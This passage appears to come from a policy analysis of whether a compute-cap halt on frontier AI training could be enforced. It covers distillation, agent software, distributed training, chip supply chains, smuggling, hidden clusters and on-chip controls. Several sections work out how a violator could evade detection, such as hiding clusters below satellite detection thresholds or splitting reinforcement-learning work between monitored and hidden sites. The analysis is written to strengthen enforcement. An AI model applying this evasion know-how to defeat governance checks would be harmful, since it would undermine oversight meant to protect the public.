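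It is uncertain how much 10²³ FLOP could improve the best models of 2026. These models have already had heavy post-training, so the easiest gains are probably gone. Another jump like the one from V3 to R1 looks unlikely within that limit. Without the limit, post-training alone might be enough to refute premise 2.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The smaller model solved 73% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of the same size, it reached 47%.

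Distillation takes very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixtieth of the post-training limit. That is also below 10²² FLOP, the level where the MIRI agreement starts to require approval. A compute cap therefore does almost nothing to prevent distillation. A company can restrict access to a closed model's outputs, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model.

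The smaller model did worse than R1, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On this evidence, distillation spreads existing capabilities but doesn't create more advanced ones, so premise 2 still stands.

If the frontier means the best public model, someone inside a company could pass it with little compute by distilling a stronger internal model and publishing the result. Rules for unreleased models would therefore have to cover their outputs as well as their weights.

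### Tools and agent software

Agent software is the program around a model that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and retry after a mistake. It doesn't change the model's weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods by estimating how much more training computation would have given the same improvement. Most of the methods surveyed matched the gain from increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. The survey also included some fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

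Those figures come from particular benchmarks and old models. The gains also overlap. Developers have since trained models to use tools and to work through problems in steps, so adding the same methods to a 2026 model would improve it less.

Still, the owner of the best model can improve its agent software as easily as anyone else, so these gains can also advance the frontier. No training cap covers them. The MIRI agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and its definition of frontier methods expressly leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that don't change the parameters. Governments can deal with this mainly by leaving a margin. If better software might help as much as a fivefold increase in training, they need to stop at least a factor of five short of a dangerous model.

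### Longer reasoning

A model can also do better by working on a problem for longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that this would weaken laws based on the size of pre-training, the initial training that produces a base model. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs at the time, and Caputo thought pre-training might be reaching its limits. The warning holds even if pre-training wasn't reaching its limits, because longer reasoning adds to whatever pre-training achieves.

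OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt each. The same model reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring system chose among 1,000 answers. But its predecessor, GPT-4o, solved only 12%, and much of the improvement between the two models came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on post-training would cover.

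Barnett points out that if dangerous gains take a great deal of inference, only large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. This seems to help only if the amount of inference is extreme. K3.1 Pro needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Sixteen chips as fast as an H100, running at a tenth of their full speed, could do that in about 20 minutes. A million attempts would take them two weeks.

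Making more attempts at a problem helps most when a computer can check the answers. This is often possible in mathematics and in finding software flaws, but much less so in designing a pathogen, where someone has to test the result in a laboratory. So longer reasoning probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement relies heavily on training remaining the main source of progress, and they see reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing. The agreement does not cap how long a model may reason. Before governments decide that a model can stay in circulation, they should test it with far more reasoning time than an ordinary user would pay for. Otherwise the model's owner may get beyond the supposed frontier just by spending more on inference.

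### Training over many small sites

A run spread over a thousand sites is still a large run, so it doesn't contradict premise 2 as worded. But the premise only helps governments if large runs need large clusters that inspectors can find. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) stress in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the newer methods change where the chips can be without reducing the computing power a developer needs. They use "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for one in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A government can order the organisation behind a distributed run to stop, but a fully decentralised run would have no such organisation.

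In ordinary training, many copies of a model each process part of the data and combine their updates after every step. An update is about as large as the model, so the copies need very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues write that such methods often cut synchronisation 500-fold.

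The loss in quality has been small in tests so far. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. Further runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed the paper's predictions, with less than a hundredth of the usual communication.

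Making up for even a small rise in error by training for longer takes a lot of extra computation. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the computation. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that a developer would need six times as much computation as in a single data centre.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model across sites without making them wait for one another. Using eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, it did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Under a halt, closing one site might therefore slow an illegal run without ending it. However,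 eight groups inside Google are very different from hundreds of small sites.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest test over the open internet, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the MIRI cap. But each participant used eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, so the agreement would have required every participant's chips to be moved into a monitored facility. *Agora* (2026) describes a run on weaker hardware, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. It took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the cap.

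A run that breaks the cap may still end far behind the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap would close in roughly five and a half years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. It noted that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

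If a halt stopped the frontier from moving, twentyfold annual growth would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But the halt would make runs above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal, which would deter most volunteers and make chips harder to get. Growth may be slowing even without a halt, since Covenant-72B came three months after Epoch AI's estimate and was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had already listed.

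Others are less confident. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the sceptic Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that nobody could govern it without total control over the world's distributed computers. The paper warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast and is a serious problem for a halt that might have to last decades.

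### A memory limit for unmonitored clusters

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that distributed training can already exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, including the cap proposed by MIRI, Rahman's own employer. The estimates become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. They depend on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, which Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies. More cautious assumptions about one kind of compression reduce the estimated useful computation from a very large network by about half.

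The MIRI agreement defines a small cluster by its speed alone. Memory also matters, because a site with more memory can hold more of the model, or all of it, and so trains more efficiently. Rahman therefore proposes also monitoring clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. This would reduce the largest model that fits on one unmonitored site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more.

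A determined state could afford that expense. The main benefit of the limit is that using more sites requires more purchases and staff, and creates more chances for someone to report the project. The limit seems to place little burden on everyone else, since ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers stay well below it.

The proposal has a side effect on the use of existing models. Kimi K3's weights exceed the limit, so a cluster that could hold them all in high-speed memory would need monitoring. This would be an unwelcome burden on the companies that run K3 if the model is safe to leave in circulation, but governments would be glad to have the rule if it turns out to be unsafe.

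### AI research through inference alone

Premise 2 is hardest to defend if companies stop training but use their chips to run thousands of AI systems that research how to train strong models with less computation. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

AI systems can do some of this research without training anything. They can write better agent software and test it on existing models, or find better ways to use reasoning time. A halt on training would hardly slow that work, but testing a new training method requires training models with it.

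METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic doesn't settle how much this matters, since Anthropic has plenty of computing power for experiments. The question is how well extra researchers can replace missing experiments. A standard formula from economics is

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each quantity equals 1 before the halt and a higher ρ means that one can replace the other more easily. As ρ approaches 0, this becomes Cotra's square-root formula. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by 100, while the halt cuts the computing power for experiments to a hundredth:

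| How well labour replaces experiments | ρ | Pace of research compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | −1 | 2% |
| Moderately (Cotra's formula) | 0 | Unchanged |
| Well | 0.5 | About 25 times faster |

Nobody knows which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour was a good substitute in one version of their model, but a poor one in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier models. Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to be large.

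The development of DiLoCo supports both views. Charles and colleagues tuned their method on small models and then correctly predicted how it would perform on one with 10 billion parameters. Each of their largest tuning runs took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about a day. Such research could continue under a halt, but slowly, because the study needed many of these runs.

But results from the smallest models were misleading. With two copies, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training at 35 million parameters and overtook it only at 2.4 billion. A team limited to tiny experiments might have dropped the idea. The run with 10 billion parameters took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have required inspectors' approval under the MIRI agreement. Confirming that a method works at the scale of Grok 4 would take far more compute.

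Even a proven method would have to make training far more efficient to defeat the cap. If Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training its equal under the cap would require a 500-fold gain in efficiency. At the rates Barnett cites, from threefold to sixtyfold a year, that gain would have taken between 18 months and six years with research at full speed. The agreement also allows only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, so nobody could legally use the new method at that scale.

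Premise 2 is therefore plausible for the first years of a halt, but it depends on how companies use the chips they keep. Multiplying a company's research labour by 100 takes large data centres. Inspectors would already be visiting these and could check them for AI research. A group with sixteen chips would be harder to supervise, but it could run only a few AI researchers, and every experiment would use chips that those researchers run on.

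## The chip supply chain and the chips already sold

Premise 3 is that governments can find and control the chips that large training runs require. A handful of firms make new AI chips, so governments know where to look for them. The chips companies have already bought are harder to find because there are millions of them and nobody has a complete list.

### From lithography to the data centre

Designing an AI chip takes a company such as Nvidia a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes EUV machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments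 could enforce limits on AI hardware. Governments could record where each machine is and block further sales. That would make it harder to build new fabs, but existing fabs would keep using the machines they already have.

TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at its plants could count the wafers going in and the chips coming out, which would cover every major American designer. A count at Nvidia alone would miss chips such as Google's TPU, whose shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Governments could also order the fabs to stop, but TSMC's most advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to shocks in chip supply at 2.7 times the American level, so a broad stoppage would hurt China more than the United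 States.

The next step, adding memory and packaging, is a narrower target. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts. TSMC joins the memory to the processor with a packaging process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of similar scale and quality. Epoch AI found in its *Data Insights* that packaging and HBM, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Phones need neither HBM nor CoWoS, so governments could stop AI chip production at this step and leave most other electronics alone.

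Inspectors can also use memory to check the chip count. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of HBM, so 10,000 undeclared Blackwells would leave 80,000 stacks unaccounted for. The check is imperfect because some packages fail in the factory and their memory is lost, so inspectors would have to monitor scrap as well as finished chips.

A registry could track each chip from packaging until it is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to how governments account for nuclear material, and notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features finer than 14 nanometres. Records are weakest after the chips leave the factory. Nvidia often delivers to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through distributors. A registry would have to track the chips through each of these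 sales until they reach the data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be enough today for governments to track each new chip into a monitored site, refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and shut any fab they could not track. If the tracking failed, governments could still halt all chip production. The fab controls would be less effective if much smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, because a simpler fab could then supply a violator. But a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied.

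This judgement covers only technical feasibility, and the paper does not work out how the United States and China would check each other. China would presumably want its own inspectors in TSMC's plants in Taiwan, whose government it does not recognise, and arranging that may be harder than the counting.

### China's own supply chain

China is building a second supply chain that doesn't use TSMC or EUV machines. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend. SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes the processors, and CXMT is China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Ascend chips are much weaker, so Huawei's output would provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

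Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the total use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Those firms had built up more than ten million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

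Lithography limits the quality of Chinese processors. American export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC uses an older kind of ultraviolet light and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Production is also slower. A wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Quantity is less of a problem. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could start 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei would need to make millions of Ascend processors a month.

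It is unclear how well these chips train large models. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, the software problems are no longer a reliable barrier.

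Huawei is a long way from competing with Nvidia, but to defeat a halt it would only need enough chips to break the compute cap. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so even the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory add up to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia already holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but in six months at 40% of full speed it could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what it took to train Grok 4. The chips at Horinger are older Ascends, and a teardown of one of the two models there found a TSMC processor and Korean memory, but the installed chips would keep working after the supply of foreign parts ran out.

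Export controls alone therefore can't enforce a worldwide halt. They can slow China down, and the bottlenecks give the United States and its allies a lot of power over every country without its own supply chain, but a worldwide halt also needs China to take part. If it does, the large plants in its supply chain are few enough to inspect, although SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own fabs, which would add to the number. If China stays out, premise 3 fails there from the first day.

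The bottlenecks will probably loosen with time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. American policy could also add to China's stock of chips much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Legal sales do at least leave a record of who bought the chips, which could help with a later halt.

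### Counting the existing stock

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of these H100-equivalents were in operation. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 adds 23 million, Huawei's adds nearly one million, and Google's TPUs added about three million in the second and third quarters. That more than doubles the stock, to about 47 million by the end of 2026, not counting chips from AMD and Amazon or the rest of Google's. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two, covers only five chip designers, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

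Most of the stock is easy to trace. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (which they call chips) had a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Nvidia's 2026 chips count for about four H100-equivalents each, so a missing million could be as few as 250,000 new chips.

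Inspectors can't locate chips just by knowing who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than location or use, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from others. Epoch AI had located only about 15% of the stock in its separate catalogue of large data centres, but it was looking only for very large sites. A search that included smaller ones would find more.

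The data can also be wrong by enough to matter. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. Epoch quickly corrected the error, but it was as large as the quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Governments could get better data on chips than Epoch AI, which works mostly from company reports and analysts' estimates. The MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have governments demand several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, then send inspectors to check whether the chips are at the recorded locations. Owners could sell their chips to the government, or keep ownership and house them in a monitored facility. Governments might also buy broken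 chips so that inspectors could certify their destruction and nobody could repair them for use elsewhere.

### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Sales records will not lead to every chip, so inspectors also need ways to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks for governments: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and asked at what facility size the measures for each task would stop working.

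They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Monitoring works chip by chip, so it doesn't depend much on how many chips a violation takes, and tracking new chips starts from a few known factories. The search has neither advantage, and smaller sites are harder to find because they leave fewer traces, employ fewer people who might report them, and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

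According to the paper, detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building and visible in satellite images. A site a tenth of that size uses the kind of equipment also found at hospitals and hotels. Electricity records are also less useful for identifying smaller sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, though it could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, while millions of American businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 chips.

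The 10,000 figure comes from very little data. Koopmanschap and Barten took it mainly from one open-source program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The two acknowledge that this shows only that detection is possible at that size, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. They cannot rule out that a determined effort could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated.

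More efficient chips make the search harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers' computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a faster rate of about 1.6-fold for the chips themselves. After three years at these rates, a 10-megawatt site would hold between 24,000 and 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. If a halt brought all new chips under monitoring, violators would no longer benefit from this trend, because they would have only the chips they held when the halt began.

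### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a violator keeps 10,000 H100s out of the count and runs them for six months. At 40% of an H100's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and with about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds in six months, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or sixty times the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴. The same calculation for smaller sites shows how far the limit lies below what satellites can find. The counts of data centres come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

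| Hidden H100s | Power | Data centres worldwide at least this large | FLOP in six months | Multiple of MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between the other two rows | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 6 × 10²³ | 0.6 |

About 160 H100s are enough to reach the MIRI agreement's limit in six months. Satellites will not find a site that small, so the agreement has to rely on accounting for the chips and on informants. Other proposals are less vulnerable to small hidden sites because they set higher caps. The highest of these caps, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take a violator with 10,000 chips eight years to reach.

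The hidden run would use about three times as much computation as GPT-4 but only an eighth as much as Grok 4. With 2026 training methods, the resulting model would probably be no better than the models still in use under a halt. Better methods would change that, and so might post-training a downloaded model, where 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI agreement's lower limit 600-fold.

The violator needs the same 10,000 chips however many others exist, so the share of chips that governments have traced is a poor measure of success. With a stock of 47 million H100-equivalents, a census that covered 99% of the world's AI chips would miss 470,000, enough for 47 clusters of 10,000. To leave fewer than 10,000 unaccounted for, governments would have had to trace 99.95% of the stock at the end of 2025, and about 99.98% a year later. If the traced share stays at the 78% that Koopmanschap and Barten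 report, the untraced stock grows over that year from 4.5 million to more than ten million.

The total number of untraced chips overstates the danger in one way. Most of these chips probably belong to small companies and universities that would declare them if the law required it, and a thousand owners with ten chips each are no threat unless someone can gather or connect their chips. The danger depends on how many undeclared chips one violator could gather or connect. Nobody knows that number, and the untraced total is only an upper limit on it.

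But the chips do not have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. Two such clusters make up the 10,000 in the example, and methods like DiLoCo would let them train one model with little loss. They therefore advise governments to track chips rather than data centres, since a state can't fill a secret building with chips if all of them are already accounted for.

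### Smuggled chips

Smuggling under American export controls suggests how hard that accounting is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is 3% of the world's stock at the time but a third of China's, enough for 66 clusters like the one in the example. It could account for more than half of the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced.

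The estimate starts from allegations in court cases and news investigations that a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Most of these allegations remain unproven. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

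Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from the known cases by guessing what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess was 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Both methods are speculative, but other evidence also suggests large flows. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found further cases in six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the problem.

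The present system is much weaker than a chip registry, so these failures don't prove that a registry would fail too. Fortune (2026) describes the system as relying on exporters' own compliance programmes. Nobody has to show where a chip is a year after the sale, and selling banned chips is legal inside China. If China joined a halt, its police would look for undeclared chips instead of tolerating the market in them. Two cases account for much of the known volume, which is also mildly encouraging because a registry would make gaps that large hard to miss.

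The smuggled chips already in China are a harder problem, because their buyers went through middlemen and may not have invoices they are willing to show an inspector. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for owners who declare them. Even then, neither side could be sure how many to expect, because the estimate's range spans more than a million chips. If Chinese owners declared 400,000, American officials could not tell whether that was nearly all of them or a quarter.

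### Consumer graphics cards

The census leaves out the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also train models. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards for later research. There are far too many of these cards in private hands to register.

Consumer cards are a poor way to break a cap, at least for now. At the pace of the Agora run, which used mostly consumer cards, its 330 contributors would need more than four years to reach the MIRI limit. Reaching it in 40 days would take about 13,000 contributors. A company or state could instead buy thousands of cards and install them itself, but those purchases would leave sales records. If such purchases became a common way around the rules, governments could restrict bulk sales, and the MIRI agreement already provides for export controls on some chips not designed for AI.

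### When the count begins

Governments could start a registry of new chips before they agree on a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is registered, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, among those that existed at the start. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power keeps growing at that rate, the chips sold in any two-year period will account for 84% of the total at the end of that period, so a registry that opened in January 2027 would cover most of the world's AI computing power by 2029.

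The 47 million H100-equivalents from before the registry would shrink to a small share of the total by 2029, but their number would fall only as owners declared them or they wore out. AI chips generally last several years, though how many is disputed. If the registry opened two years later and growth continued at the same pace, there would be about 290 million H100-equivalents to search for.

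## Controls built into and around chips

Even if governments know from a registry where a chip is, its owner could still use it to train a forbidden model. Under the MIRI agreement, the world's AI chips keep running, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s, at 40% of full speed, would reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. So premise 3 also requires governments to control what known chips do. They could try to do this with features inside the chips, devices attached to them, or inspectors in the data centre.

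### How training differs from inference

Training and inference use the same chips for much the same arithmetic, so they are easier to tell apart by the traffic between chips than by the number of operations. After every step of ordinary training, the chips exchange an update the size of the model, which is a terabyte for a trillion parameters at one byte each. In inference, the chips that hold one copy of a model exchange data quickly with each other, but the only outside traffic they need is incoming questions and outgoing answers. A rack of chips serving a language model probably sends and receives a few megabytes per second.

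Training also needs more memory, because the chips have to store both the weights and a running record of recent changes to each parameter. For a model like Kimi K3, this training state would take roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, about ten times as much as the published weights.

The hardest difference to disguise between training a model and running it is that training depends on stored progress. Each step of a training run builds on the last, so erasing the run's state would force it to start over. When a model is only answering users, each answer depends on its fixed weights and the conversation so far, so an operator could erase everything except the weights after each conversation without losing anything.

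The differences between training and inference are blurring, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this method, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation, as it did for INTELLECT-2. A violator could generate attempts in a monitored data centre, where they would look like ordinary use, and update the weights on a small hidden cluster. The new weights would still have to get back into the data centre, but a compressed update can be much smaller than the model. Inspectors could counter this by checking that the data centre runs only approved weights. They can do less about distillation, because no measurement of a chip can show whether someone will later use a model's answers to train another model.

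### Location reporting

The simplest control checks where a chip is. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that whoever holds the key is at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

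This control already exists in Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia introduced in 2025. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026), and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Even if all those GPUs were new chips, each equivalent to four H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's stock.

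Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for location verification. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check could show that a chip was in Shenzhen rather than Malaysia, but not whether it was in a declared data centre or a warehouse across town.

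A location check doesn't show what the chip is doing. It also requires everyone to trust whoever controls the keys and servers. An American regulator may trust Nvidia, but China would have little reason to accept an American company's word about chips in American data centres.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, approved the move on 3 December. As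 of 4 December the defence bill had not become law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

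In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is easier to believe because Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later.

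The Act may turn out to be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. The text doesn't rule out surprise visits, so much depends on how the Commerce Department writes the rules.

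The larger problem for a halt is that the Act covers only exported chips, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States and any that Huawei makes. It would still give governments practice at tracking chips, as well as records that a later registry could use.

### Licences that expire

A stronger control makes a chip stop working unless its owner keeps getting permission to use it. James Petrie described a version called offline licensing in 2024. A regulator issues a digital licence for a particular chip and signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, checks the signature and lets the chip run until the licence expires and the owner has to load a new one. The chip never needs to connect to the internet.

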